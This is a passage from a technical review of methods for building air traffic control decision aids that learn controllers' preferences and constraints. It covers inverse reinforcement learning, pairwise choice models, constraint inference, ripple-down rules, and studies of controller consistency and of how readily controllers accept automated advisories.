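A filter on the output can block barred or unsafe proposals, but it cannot supply the turn the controller would have made. In unfamiliar traffic, the proposals that pass the filter may still be late or clumsy, and replacing a rejected proposal with the nearest permitted action could take the traffic even further from the recorded situations. The filter also cannot enforce a prohibition that the developers don't know about. Frequent rejections are still a useful warning, and an aid could withhold its advice when they occur.

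### Training in a simulator

Another way to prepare a model for unrecorded situations is to train it in a simulator and reward it for behaving like a controller. In *An Interactive Conflict Solver for Learning Air Traffic Conflict Resolutions*, Tran, Pham and colleagues (2020) did this with one controller's decisions.

The controller saw 500 conflicts, each between two aircraft with three others nearby. Only one aircraft could manoeuvre, and the controller rerouted it by clicking on its path and dragging a turning point to a new place, while the display showed whether any conflict remained. The researchers used 400 of these solutions to train a software agent by trial and error. The agent received a large penalty for failing to separate the aircraft and a smaller one for placing its turning point far from the controller's. The researchers wrote these penalties themselves, so the method is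 not inverse reinforcement learning.

On the other 100 conflicts, over 65% of the agent's solutions had a penalty below 100, which Tran and colleagues describe as close to the controller's. That corresponds to turning points within about 10 NM of each other, which is a generous standard. Turning points 5 NM to the left and 5 NM to the right of the original track are only 10 NM apart, but one could send the aircraft behind the traffic and the other ahead of it, so the solutions could differ on what matters most to a controller.

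The penalty for losing separation has a similar weakness. The researchers state that a failed solution receives a penalty of at least 1,000 points, but in their formula the penalty appears to shrink smoothly to zero as the miss distance approaches 5 NM. A solution with a miss distance of 4.9 NM would then receive a very small penalty and could count as close.

Tran and colleagues also assumed that the controller used a consistent strategy. If the controller solves similar conflicts in different ways, a model that predicts an average may blend a left turn with a right one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* by using a diffusion model. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until it has a score for each action. Different noise can lead to different actions, so the model can produce several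 good solutions to the same conflict.

The simulated aircraft chose from 27 actions every 30 seconds. It could turn 5° left or right or go straight, change its speed by 50 knots or hold it, and climb or descend one level or stay level. With an ordinary learned policy, the aircraft nearly always climbed and turned left in a head-on conflict. The diffusion model also generated another option, in which the aircraft stayed level and slowed down.

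With 48 other aircraft in the area, the model's aircraft reached its destination in 94.1% of 1,000 runs and lost separation in 2.8%. The best of four other methods lost separation in 7.2%. Replacing the model's diffusion part with a policy that favoured a single solution raised its rate of lost separation to 12.3%. But even 2.8% would be far too high for real traffic. A mask removed infeasible actions, but training enforced the required separation only through a penalty.

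The main limitation for an aid's designers is that the model learned from simulated rewards, not from controllers. It can produce several workable solutions, but Li and colleagues did not test which a controller would choose. A team could train a similar model on controllers' decisions, or use the existing model to generate options and then rank them by learned preferences.

### Inferring a cost from flight paths

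Researchers can try to work out the rewards from behaviour instead of writing them, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) mentions an early application that learned an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights.

In *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control*, Tolstaya, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) applied it to three days of arrivals at Seattle-Tacoma airport. They divided the airspace into small cells by position, height and direction of flight, and gave every cell a cost of 100. The program then went through the recorded arrivals one at a time:

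1. A planner looked for the cheapest path between the arrival's start and end points.
2. The program raised the cost of the cells on the planner's path.
3. It lowered the cost of the cells on the path that the real aircraft had flown.

Where the two paths overlapped, the changes cancelled out. After many repetitions, the planner's paths followed the real ones closely. The researchers then held these costs constant and had the program learn how much space to leave between aircraft.

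Many different costs can explain the same behaviour. A cost of zero everywhere, for instance, would make all paths equally good and so fit anything a controller did. Tolstaya and colleagues deal with this by assuming that a path's probability is proportional to e^(−cost), so a path that costs one point less is about 2.7 times as likely. The program then looks for the costs that make the recorded paths most probable. The assumption also allows for controllers who are not perfectly consistent.

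Unlike a program that copies recorded flights, the planner can start from anywhere, including places that no recorded aircraft visited. Developers can also give it a model of a different aircraft without relearning the costs. But the arrivals mostly reflect published routes, which the researchers wanted to reproduce and which a designer could have read off a chart. The program may therefore have learned little about controllers' own preferences.

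Cells that no arrival crossed are a bigger problem. The planner multiplies distance by one plus the cell's cost, so each mile through an untouched cell counts as 101 miles. This nearly bans airspace that aircraft may not have needed in those three days. Tolstaya and colleagues suggest that the learned costs might show which airspace is unused and so available to other aircraft. A high cost could therefore mean that airspace is forbidden or that it is free, and we cannot tell which from the flight paths alone.

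### Learning from choices between two turns

A recorded decision usually shows what the controller chose but not what else they considered. In pairwise learning, the controller sees two solutions to the same conflict and says which is better, so both options are on record.

Suppose that the team shows a controller the worked encounter ten times, mixed in with other conflicts. The controller can turn A right by 10°, for a miss distance of 7.5 NM, or by 15°, for 9.8 NM. The controller chooses the larger turn eight times. A simple model gives each turn a score:

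score = s × miss distance in NM − t × degrees of turn

Here s is the value of an extra mile of separation, and t is the cost of an extra degree of turn. In a logistic model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another equals the difference between their scores. The odds are 8 to 2, or 4, and the larger turn adds 2.3 NM and 5°, so:

2.3s − 5t = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

This is one equation with two unknowns. With no penalty for turning (t = 0), s = 0.60, and with t = 1, s = 2.78. Both pairs of weights fit the ten choices equally well, although they describe very different controllers.

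Showing the controller the same ten choices again would not help, and comparing turns of 5° and 10° in this encounter would not help either. The larger turn again adds 2.3 NM, so the left side of the equation would be the same. If the controller chose the larger turn nine times out of ten, the right side would be ln 9, and no weights could satisfy both equations exactly. With enough choices to rule out chance, this would suggest that the score has the wrong form. For example, the first mile above the minimum may be worth more than the third.

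The team needs a different geometry. Suppose B starts closer, 20 NM east and 14 NM south of A. Turns of 10° and 15° then give miss distances of about 6.3 and 7.3 NM, so the extra 5° adds only 1 NM. If the controller now chooses the larger turn in four cases out of ten, the second equation is:

s − 5t = ln(4/6) ≈ −0.41

Together the equations give s = 1.38 and t = 0.36. This controller would accept a little under 4° of extra turn for one more mile.

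Those weights work for the cases that produced them but fail elsewhere. In the original encounter, the score keeps rising as the turn gets larger, up to 90°. An aid that picked the highest score would turn A due south to pass B at 40 NM, which no controller would want. Extra separation must lose its value at some point, and the two controllers in Guleria and colleagues' study averaged less than 9 NM. To fix this, the team would have to include pairs with larger turns and probably stop counting miles above some limit.

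Ten choices give a very rough estimate of a controller's preference. If a controller chose the larger turn eight times out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for how often they would choose it in the long run is 44% to 97%. The logistic model also gives every option some chance of being chosen, so it cannot represent a prohibition, and the aid still needs a mask to exclude forbidden manoeuvres.

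The choice of features matters too. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method that learned from choices between pairs of aircraft trajectories and could use up to 30 features. An artificial judge made the choices using known formulas that included only some of those features, so researchers could check whether the method recovered the right answer. A real controller may care about something that isn't among the features, such as whether the next sector is busy.

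### Inferring constraints

Constraint inference aims to recover the limits that the other methods miss. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) explains that, unlike inverse reinforcement learning, constraint inference takes the reward as known. The method compares the expert with a policy that pursues the same reward. If the policy keeps going to places the expert avoids, the method proposes a constraint that separates the policy's behaviour from the expert's. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, combine this aim with copying the expert, so that the learned policy also keeps to the constraints in the demonstrations.

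Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn constraints from safe demonstrations alone. This matters in air traffic, where breaking a limit to provide examples would be unacceptable. Their program learns from the demonstrations how the system moves. It then generates small variations on the expert's path that would have earned a higher reward. Since the expert could have taken these paths but didn't, the program treats them as examples of what the constraint forbids. In simulated robot tasks, the method recovered constraints better than earlier methods that also avoided new trials.

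The reasoning depends on the expert being close to optimal and on the reward being correct, though an appendix to the paper considers unknown rewards. Suppose developers include distance and fuel in a controller's reward but forget workload. A controller who avoids speed control because it needs close monitoring will then appear to give up reward for no reason, and the program may record speed control as forbidden. It could also mistake an oversight or an old habit for a limit.

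Constraints are harder to infer when experts want different things, because a path that one avoids may suit another. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) tried to separate shared constraints from personal preferences in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. They simulated two experts on a 6 × 6 grid. One preferred to cross grass and the other rocks, but neither could enter water. The program received ten paths from each expert, with no record of whose they were.

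It sorted the paths into two groups and estimated the preferences of each. It then tested a ban on each square that neither expert had visited, and kept the ban if it made the recorded paths sufficiently more probable. A ban can do this by removing alternative paths, which leaves more probability for the ones the experts took.

The program correctly banned the water, but it also banned several ordinary squares that neither expert had needed to cross. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this resulted from limited data. False bans could be a much larger problem in an airspace, which has far more possible situations than a grid of 36 squares.

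### Why an absent manoeuvre proves little

The false bans come from treating a manoeuvre's absence from the recorded decisions as evidence that it is forbidden. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the controller would have used the manoeuvre if it were permitted.

Suppose a controller considers a manoeuvre permitted and would choose it in 5% of suitable conflicts. The chance that it never appears in 36 independent decisions is 0.95³⁶, or about 0.16. If the controller would choose it only 0.1% of the time, the chance that it never appears in 720 decisions is 0.999⁷²⁰, or about 0.49.

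| How often the controller would choose it | Decisions on record | Chance that it never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 59 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 720 | 0.49 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 0.05 |

If the manoeuvre is prohibited and the controller always obeys the rule, it will never appear in the record. If it is allowed but rarely used, the chance that it is absent from all 720 decisions is about 50%. Its absence is therefore only about twice as likely under a prohibition as under rare use, and a team that began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should now put the chance of a prohibition at about 67%. Even with 720 decisions, which is more than either controller made in Guleria and colleagues' first study, there is a one-in-three chance that the aid would forbid an acceptable manoeuvre if it treated the absence as a prohibition.

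Real decisions are also less independent than this calculation assumes. A hundred conflicts at the same crossing may all have the same easy solution, so the team would learn little more from them than from ten.

A manoeuvre can be missing from the data for reasons that have nothing to do with the controller. Guleria and colleagues' 1,183 resolutions contain no level changes because the researchers limited the experiment to turns. A program given only these data could wrongly infer, with very strong statistical support, that controllers in Singapore never use level changes.

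### Finding better evidence

The most direct way to tell prohibitions from preferences is to ask the controllers. A model fitted to recorded decisions can identify manoeuvres that are unexpectedly rare, and the team can then ask controllers whether each is forbidden or just one they prefer to avoid. The model helps because it can point to possible rules that controllers never thought to mention.

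Rejected advisories help reveal preferences because they can show which options a controller saw and turned down. The aid should record the advisory, the traffic at that moment, what the controller did instead and, if possible, a brief reason. Without the reason, a rejection is ambiguous, because the controller may have been too busy to read the advisory or may already have started another plan. The aid also can't collect rejections of manoeuvres it never proposes, so these records would not reveal a manoeuvre that its software wrongly forbids.

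The interface can record other options the controller rejected. In Tran and colleagues' study, the display showed which positions would work as the controller dragged the turning point, but the researchers saved only the final position. A record of the whole movement might have shown which workable positions the controller passed over, though the mouse would have crossed some of them only by chance.

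The strongest test is a staged case that makes the suspected forbidden manoeuvre tempting. For example, if the controller seems to avoid turning one aircraft ahead of another, other traffic can block the turn behind and leave the turn ahead open. Zhang and colleagues' program looks for such options near paths the expert has already taken, but in a simulator the team can create them deliberately. The staged case should leave at least one other safe solution so that the controller isn't forced to break a rule.

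If a controller who merely dislikes turning ahead would still do so in half of these staged cases, the chance of five refusals in a row would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Five well-designed cases can therefore be stronger evidence than 720 ordinary decisions. The cases should differ in geometry and be mixed with routine traffic, because a controller who recognises the test may follow the textbook more strictly than usual.

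## Handling rules that depend on context

A sound, correctly encoded rule can still produce a wrong advisory if the aid lacks a fact that the controller has, if the rule conflicts with another rule, or if the controller's aim has changed. Each problem needs a different repair, so the team should identify the cause before rewriting the rule.

### Missing facts

In *Understanding the Human Factors Limitations of Automated Conflict Resolution*, Surakitbanharn, Dao and colleagues (2021) set out to learn what tacit knowledge controllers use in hazardous weather. They interviewed one controller, who had over 20 years of experience at the unit that handles arrivals and departures in Southern California. The three interviews, in February 2014, lasted 30 to 60 minutes each, and one took place beside live traffic. Despite the study's aim, none of the findings concerns weather. The researchers suggest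 that cargo pilots may be willing to pass closer to a storm than passenger pilots, but they don't attribute this to the controller.

The interviews produced examples of facts that an aid might lack. Aircraft from one airline tended to keep their speed up on the way in, and controllers spaced them accordingly. Suppose an aid expects two arrivals 6 NM apart to fly at 180 knots, but the follower belongs to this airline and flies at 200. The aid has the correct spacing rule but the wrong speed, so it does not predict that the gap will shrink by a third of a nautical mile each minute, to 5 NM after three minutes.

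In another example, there was a preference for two cargo aircraft from different cities to land close together. The researchers guess that this saved the ground crew from waiting. An aid that separated the two landings to reduce total delay would have gone against that preference.

Controllers can lack facts too. *Co-constructing safety* (Gyles and Bearman, 2025) describes an approach controller who mistook an Airbus A330 for a medium aircraft. The A330 was in the heavy category, which produces more dangerous wake, so the smaller aircraft behind it needed 5 NM of spacing. The controller aimed for 4 NM and told the follower to keep its speed up, which would have been reasonable behind a medium aircraft. The spacing was down to 4.9 NM when the controller noticed the mistake. An aid should therefore display the facts behind its advisory, such as "5 NM because the leader is heavy", so that controllers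 can find errors in the software's data and correct their own.

### Colliding rules

At Gillespie Field, an airport near San Diego, aircraft departing to the north-west climb on a heading of 320°. This takes them head-on towards aircraft using a satellite-guided approach to runway 17. Controllers can turn the departures west once they are high enough, but the military controls the airspace there, so the turn needs extra coordination. Surakitbanharn and colleagues report that, as a result, departures wait on the ground for about 20 minutes when there is an arrival on that approach.

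The rules about arrivals, minimum height and military airspace are all reasonable, but together they leave a departure no immediate way out. Ranked relaxation would have the aid break the least important rule, whereas the controller breaks none and either holds the departure or coordinates with the military. The rule record should therefore list such alternatives, or the aid will treat the situation as unsolvable when the departure could wait. The researchers also suggest leaving larger gaps between arrivals so that departures can get out, which would change the spacing rule to relieve a problem caused by the other rules.

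### Changed aims

Gyles and Bearman studied how controllers switch their main aim from efficiency to safety. They argue that controllers normally pursue efficiency and treat safety as a constraint. If separation is at risk, safety becomes the main aim, and controllers give up efficiency to restore it.

The researchers began with 231 incident reports from one air navigation service provider and kept the 27 that involved at least two controllers. These covered 118 minutes of traffic. Gyles, who has over 35 years of experience in air traffic control, inferred the aim behind every action in each report. A second researcher checked six reports and largely agreed.

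One study found 27 changes of aim that controllers had worked out between them. A controller stated the change openly in only one case. The change showed in a new plan in 13 cases and in a new action in the other 13. Only 13 of the 27 changes took the minimum of one exchange and one action, and the other 14 took more.

In one incident, a light training aircraft was practising an approach ahead of a much faster Boeing 737. The approach controller had thought the 737 was going to another runway. The controllers first turned the training aircraft to heading 360, intending to put it back in sequence behind the 737. About 20 seconds later, the tower controller saw that this would not keep the two far enough apart. The controllers changed the training aircraft's heading to 330 and kept it at 2,000 feet, because it would fly faster level than climbing. An aid still planning the new sequence would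 have had no basis for proposing either change.

Context also affects the software's objective function. An aid might normally minimise extra distance while keeping aircraft 5 NM apart. Once two aircraft are closer than that, every option violates the constraint, at least for a while, so the aid can't use it to choose between options. The aid then needs a different objective, such as restoring separation as quickly as possible.

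A decision aid can't rely on the controller to announce a change in context. In the one incident where a controller did so, an automatic conflict alert had appeared nine seconds earlier, so an alert may be a better trigger. Gyles and Bearman propose that controllers announce the change with a standard phrase such as "safety alert", which software could also detect, but they did not test this.

The study shows that such changes occur, but not how often. The researchers chose incidents in which they expected to find such changes and relied on investigators' reports. They also inferred most of the aims from the actions, so another expert might describe some of these cases as a change of method.

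### The same airspace under high demand

A heavier workload can change a controller's methods even if the aim stays the same. In *How do Air Traffic Controllers Use Automation and Tools Differently*, Kraut, Mercer and colleagues compared two retired controllers, called Alpha and Zulu, who handled identical simulated traffic bound for Atlanta. Both had to deliver aircraft to a set point within 25 seconds of schedule. The researchers chose them because observers had noticed that they worked differently, and focused on the busiest of 17 trials.

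In most trials, Alpha relied on speed changes and published descent procedures, while Zulu mainly changed levels and speeds. In the busy trial, both gave more heading instructions. Alpha's aircraft left their routes five times, compared with an average of 0.94 across all trials, and Zulu's did so 15 times, compared with an average of 4.53. But level changes became a larger share of Alpha's clearances and a smaller share of Zulu's, so a single set of "busy" rules would have suited one of them badly.

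In that trial, Alpha's aircraft flew an average of 16.9 miles beyond the 200-mile minimum and Zulu's flew 11.8. Alpha's workload ratings also rose more. Kraut and colleagues suggest that tools should adapt to the controller's current strategy, but did not build such a tool. Two people and one busy trial can't show which strategy is better. The traffic scenario was also fairly new to the controllers, so some of the changes may have come from unfamiliarity rather than demand.

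### Ripple-down rules

Teams can't list every such condition in advance, but they can add conditions as errors appear. *Ripple Down Rules*, a University of New South Wales page, summarises the reasoning in a 1990 paper by Compton and Jansen. They argued that experts can't explain how they reach a conclusion, and instead justify it in a way that fits the case in front of them. A rule taken from one case should therefore apply only in similar circumstances until another case shows otherwise.

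With ripple-down rules, an expert corrects a wrong conclusion in four steps:

1. The expert gives the right conclusion for the case.
2. The software shows how the case differs from the one stored with the rule that went wrong.
3. The expert picks one or more of these differences as the conditions of an exception.
4. The software attaches the exception to that rule and stores the new case with it as a test.

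The software considers an exception only after the rule above it has applied, and the last rule whose conditions hold gives the conclusion.

Suppose an aid advises on arrivals that don't keep to their assigned speeds. Rules 1 and 2 below follow the Southern California controller's account, and rule 3 is an illustration suggested by the incident with the training aircraft.

- **Rule 1:** If an arrival's speed will cost it the required spacing, take that aircraft out of the sequence.
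- **Rule 2, an exception to rule 1:** If that aircraft is the leader and slowed down too early, take out the follower.
- **Rule 3, an exception to rule 2:** If the leader is practising an approach and will not land, take out the leader.

| Case | Advisory before correction | Rules that apply | Final advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The follower is too fast, and both will land | None needed | 1 | Take out the follower |
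| 2. The leader slows too early, and both will land | Take out the leader | 1, 2 | Take out the follower |
| 3. The leader slows too early and is only practising | Take out the follower | 1, 2, 3 | Take out the leader |
| 4. The follower is too fast, and the leader is only practising | None needed | 1 | Take out the follower |

The controller added one exception in response to case 2 and another in response to case 3. These exceptions are narrow enough to leave case 4 unchanged. Its leader is also practising, but rule 2 does not apply, so the aid never reaches rule 3. A general rule such as "always take out an aircraft that is practising" would have changed the advisory in case 4 as well.

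Because of this narrowness, if controllers also want the practising aircraft taken out in case 4, one of them has to enter almost the same exception again under rule 1.

The stored cases protect earlier corrections. When the controller adds rule 3, its condition must be true of case 3 and false of case 2. "The leader slowed too early" would fail because it is true of both. But "the leader is a light aircraft" would pass if the leader in case 2 was an airliner, and the aid would then remove light aircraft that intended to land. Compton, Preston and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*. In a later version of the method, the expert must distinguish the new case from all the stored cases that the new rule could affect. Experts usually wrote a precise enough rule after seeing two or three of these stored cases.

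Ripple-down rules can only use facts that the software records. If it doesn't record that an aircraft is practising, the controller can't choose that as a condition until the team adds it to the data.

### Results from systems in use

Most of the operational evidence comes from medical laboratories. UNSW's page describes a pathology laboratory that used the method to add clinical comments to patients' results. Its pathologists built more than 16,000 rules as a minor addition to their normal work. Experts also built an earlier pathology system, PEIRS, by adding rules while it was in routine use.

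*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) reports on several years of user logs from Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that sells the method. Experts kept adding rules for years and could add them very quickly, regardless of the rule base's size or age. These results show that experts can maintain a large set of exceptions, but they don't measure how often the advice was right.

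Writing exceptions to rules would be harder in air traffic control than in pathology. A laboratory result stays the same while a pathologist considers it, but a controller who rejects an advisory has to deal with the traffic first. The aid would need to record the traffic situation so that the controller could write the exception after the shift.

Most of this work also concerns classification, in which the software picks a conclusion for each case. Compton and colleagues only proposed a way to handle plans whose parts depend on one another. The method may therefore be better suited to choosing between a turn and a level change than to designing a whole sequence of clearances. The aid should still check each exception's advisory against the hard constraints, so that a hasty correction can't override a prohibition.

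### Other ways to handle context

| Method | What it costs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Add an exception | Controllers' time to review and correct advisories, sometimes repeatedly for similar cases | A wrong advisory that the team can trace to one rule |
| Add a feature to a learned model | New data, retraining and a repeat of all tests | Errors that remain in rare cases, or new ones in cases that used to work |
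| Switch between rule sets | A full set of rules for each mode and a reliable trigger | Many unsuitable advisories at once, or frequent changes of mode |
| Withhold advice | No help in unfamiliar traffic, and needless silence in some ordinary traffic | A gap where an advisory should be, or a wrong advisory with no warning |

If an airline operates 2% of arrivals, 1,000 recorded decisions will include only about 20 of its flights. A learned model may need many more to learn the airline's habits, while a controller can write an exception after seeing one flight. But a model can learn how much a gradual change in wind or speed should matter, while written rules would need a long list of exceptions to do the same.

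Switching rule sets seems to work best when the aim changes, because a new aim affects most of the rules at once. The aid should display which set is in force. The trigger for switching needs some tolerance, like the height limits in TCAS, so that the aid doesn't keep changing sets.

### Withholding advice

An aid can give no advice when a situation falls outside the tested conditions. Compton and colleagues tried a simple version of this. For each path through the rules, their software recorded the range of values that had occurred for every data item. It warned when a new case fell outside any of these ranges.

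They tested this with a simulated expert, built by machine learning, that corrected a set of ripple-down rules. The set started empty and grew as the software worked through 21,822 thyroid cases, or positions from chess and tic-tac-toe. In the runs below, the simulated expert corrected every error.

| Data | Errors that drew a warning | Cases with an unnecessary warning |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests | 92% | About 15% |
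| Chess endgames | 81% | 7% |
| Tic-tac-toe endgames | 72% | 14% |

In the thyroid data, roughly six out of seven warnings were unnecessary, because errors were much rarer than unusual values. An aid that withheld advice whenever there was a warning would have given none in 17 to 18% of cases. When the simulated expert corrected only the errors that drew a warning, the share of errors detected fell to 86%. The software repeated some errors because they had drawn no warning and were never corrected.

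Most of the missed thyroid errors involved several results that were each only slightly abnormal but together pointed to a different conclusion. The software checked one value at a time, so it found nothing unusual. In tic-tac-toe, a single square means little without the others, which helps explain the poorer result.

Air traffic probably resembles the board games in this respect. Two aircraft can each have an ordinary speed, level and heading and still be about to collide. Designers could reduce the problem by also checking values calculated from both aircraft's data, such as the miss distance and the time until the tracks cross.

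An earlier study with a human expert missed no errors, but about 40% of cases drew unnecessary warnings. The expert said he could easily write rules to dismiss most of them. For example, an unusually high level of one hormone is no reason to doubt a diagnosis that a high level supports. The researchers proposed a second set of rules to do this but had not tested it. In an air traffic aid, such a rule might prevent the aid from withholding an advisory just because the gap between two aircraft is unusually large.

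### Whether exceptions ever end

One objection to ripple-down rules is that the exceptions never end. The user logs support this, since experts were still adding rules after years of use. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* assumes they did so because changes were needed and the software made them easy. Some exceptions are unavoidable because the work changes. At Gillespie Field, the 20-minute delay did not exist before the satellite-guided approach was introduced, so even a complete set of the old rules would have needed a new one.

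An unfinished rule base can be useful if corrections are easy to make and the remaining errors are rare and harmless. A falling rate of corrections is evidence that errors are becoming rarer overall, but it is weak evidence about rare situations. Suppose an aid starts with errors in 10 common kinds of conflict, each making up 1% of all conflicts, and 100 rare kinds, each making up 0.01%. Suppose also that controllers notice every error and that one correction permanently fixes the aid's errors in that kind of conflict.

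| Conflicts so far | Common kinds still wrong | Rare kinds still wrong | Advisories that need correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0 | About 90 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0 | About 37 | 0.4% |

After 1,000 conflicts, the rate of corrections has fallen by more than 90%, but about 90 of the 100 rare errors remain. A long run without any corrections can also leave rare errors undetected. A kind of conflict that makes up 0.01% of the total has a 74% chance of never occurring in 3,000 conflicts. Clumsy turns and dangerous ones also count equally in the rate of corrections, so the errors that remain could be the most serious.

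Corrections can also become rarer without the aid improving. A winter with no thunderstorms would not test the aid's weather rules, and busy controllers may ignore bad advisories instead of correcting them. They may also start to accept advisories they would once have rejected. The team can check for this by asking a controller who was not on duty to review a random sample of the advisories, including accepted ones.

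## Choosing between a model of one controller and a model of many

A controller who would have solved a conflict differently may object to a colleague's advisory for that reason alone. The team building the aid therefore has to decide whether to fit a personal model to one controller's decisions or a group model to the pooled decisions of many.

The choice depends on controllers' consistency and consensus. Consistency is how far one controller solves the same problem the same way each time, and consensus is how far different controllers solve it the same way. If controllers agree, one group model will suit them all. If they disagree but each is consistent, a personal model can capture habits that a group model would miss. If a controller is inconsistent, even a personal model will often propose solutions that the controller doesn't want at the time.

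### How steady controllers' habits are

Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015), in *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, measured both consistency and consensus in nine trainees and five experienced controllers in Sweden. Each person solved the same conflict four times and could change only headings and speeds. Two aircraft at the same level and speed were on course to meet at right angles in the middle of the sector, and the geometry gave no reason to move one rather than the other. The researchers mirrored the scenario and mixed it with others so that participants would not recognise it.

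Participants looked more or less consistent depending on how the researchers described their solutions. Suppose a controller turns aircraft A behind aircraft B in one run and B behind A in the next. The controller looks consistent if the description records only that one aircraft was turned behind the other, but inconsistent if it records which aircraft was turned or which passed in front.

Eight of the 14 participants moved one aircraft first in two runs and the other first in the remaining two, as we might expect if they didn't care which one they moved. Only one participant chose the same aircraft, the same kind of instruction and the same direction all four times. But 11 participants usually turned the first aircraft to the same side of the other. In at least three of the four runs, seven turned it behind and four turned it ahead.

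Making the same choice at least three times out of four is weak evidence of a habit. Someone who chose "behind" or "ahead" by tossing a coin would do it 62.5% of the time, so about nine of the 14 participants should meet that standard by chance. Six participants made the same choice all four times, which is better evidence. A coin-tosser would do that one time in eight, so we would expect about two such participants by chance. The probability of getting six or more is about 0.5%, so at least some of these people did have a steady habit.

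Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, also analysed how 16 Irish controllers solved four other conflicts, each repeated four times. Westin expected the controllers to agree because the geometry of each conflict favoured a particular solution, but they did not. For one conflict, the 63 recorded solutions included 32 different combinations of aircraft, instruction and direction, and only one controller used the same combination at least three times. Westin concludes that individual controllers are consistent in broad choices, such as whether one aircraft passes behind or ahead of the other, but not in details such as the exact heading, and that they often disagree with each other even about the broad choices.

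The time at which each controller first acted also varied between runs. Eight of the 14 Swedish participants first acted within the same 15-second window in all four runs, but for the other six the window was 22 to 35 seconds wide. Most of them acted between the simulator's amber and red warnings, so the spread might have been larger without those warnings. An aid that waits until a controller's usual time to act will sometimes be too late.

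Participants' stated preferences were a poor guide to what they did. Eight participants each consistently left one aircraft at the back, and for seven of them it was the same aircraft. When the researchers later showed participants a picture of the conflict, nobody said they would send that aircraft behind, and four said they would send the other.

Inconsistency may also indicate poorer performance. In a simulation with 12 controllers that Westin reviews, less consistent performance was associated with more and longer losses of separation. A personal model could therefore be hardest to build for the controllers who most need good advice.

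### Controllers' own solutions in disguise

Strategic conformance is the apparent match between how an aid and a controller solve a problem. MUFASA, a European research project, tested its effect without building a model, by showing controllers replays of their own solutions as if software had produced them.

The 16 Irish controllers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience, first solved short traffic scenarios by hand. The scenarios contained four conflicts, each in four rotated versions with renamed exit points. About three weeks later the controllers worked the same traffic again, this time with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its advisories repeated the controller's own solution to that conflict. The other half repeated a colleague's solution, which also worked but moved a different aircraft or used a different kind or direction of instruction. Controllers had 15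 seconds to accept or reject each advisory. Afterwards they reported that they had not recognised their own solutions.

| Advisory | Accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's own solution | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 4.9 seconds |
| A colleague's different solution | 145 of 256 (56.6%) | 5.9 seconds |

(Westin describes 16 runs per controller, which would give 256 advisories in all, but reports 512.)

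Controllers accepted their own solutions 18 percentage points more often than their colleagues' solutions, and a second faster. However, the researchers had picked the colleagues' solutions because they differed from the controller's own. A group model would often propose something closer to the controller's own method, so a perfect personal model would probably beat it by less than 18 points.

The amount of traffic affected acceptance almost as much as whose solution it was. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suspects that under time pressure they didn't fully evaluate the advisories they accepted. If so, a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the advice is good.

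Oddly, controllers rejected their own solutions 64 times out of 256 (25%). Inconsistency in their own choices could explain this. Suppose they rejected only solutions that differed from what they would have chosen at that moment, and rejected those at the same rate as their colleagues' solutions (43.4%). About 58% of the replays (0.25 ÷ 0.434) would then have to differ from the controller's choice on the day. That share is high, but the same controllers rarely repeated an exact combination of aircraft, instruction and direction.

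They may also have distrusted the simulator. Its display, which was new to them, drew a ring around the selected aircraft and coloured the headings that would lead to a conflict. *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation*, by Borst, Westin and Hilburn, describes an early trial of this display. Three retired controllers were sceptical of it and had losses of separation in half the scenarios, while two students had none. However, the controllers had a lower-resolution screen, and five people are far too few for a comparison.

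Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, studied the Swedish trainees and controllers to find the cause. The trainees accepted 14 of 18 advisories that followed their own habits and 12 of 18 that followed a colleague's, a difference that chance could easily produce. Half of the time they used a display that showed more about the surrounding aircraft. They said they understood this display better but accepted no more advisories with it.

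The experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories. Their acceptance did not visibly depend on whether the solution was their own or a colleague's, or on whether the researchers said it came from a human or from software. Two participants admitted to accepting advisories they disagreed with, and one commented that there had been no reason to distrust them. With controllers like these, an aid could have a high acceptance rate and still keep proposing solutions they dislike.

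### Networks trained on twelve novices

A real aid has to predict what a controller would do in a conflict that the controller has not yet solved. In *Conformal automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks*, van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2019) tried this by training a separate network, of a kind that learns patterns in images, on each person's solutions to simulated conflicts. The input was pictures of the possible headings and speeds. The networks predicted the type and direction of a person's instructions reasonably well. The team returned to the subject in *Toward individual-sensitive automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks* (2020).

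Westin, Borst and colleagues later built on this method and summarise its results in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. The 12 participants had no experience as controllers but knew something about the work. A network trained on one person's solutions predicted that person's choices significantly better than a network trained on everyone's. The personal networks also predicted choices better for participants who were more consistent.

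So a personal model can predict better than a group model, even though the group model has more data. But novices have not trained at the same college or worked in the same unit, so they may differ from one another more than licensed controllers do. That would make a group model less accurate for novices than it would be in a control centre. Better prediction also doesn't guarantee that people will prefer the resulting advice.

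### Personal, group and optimised advisories

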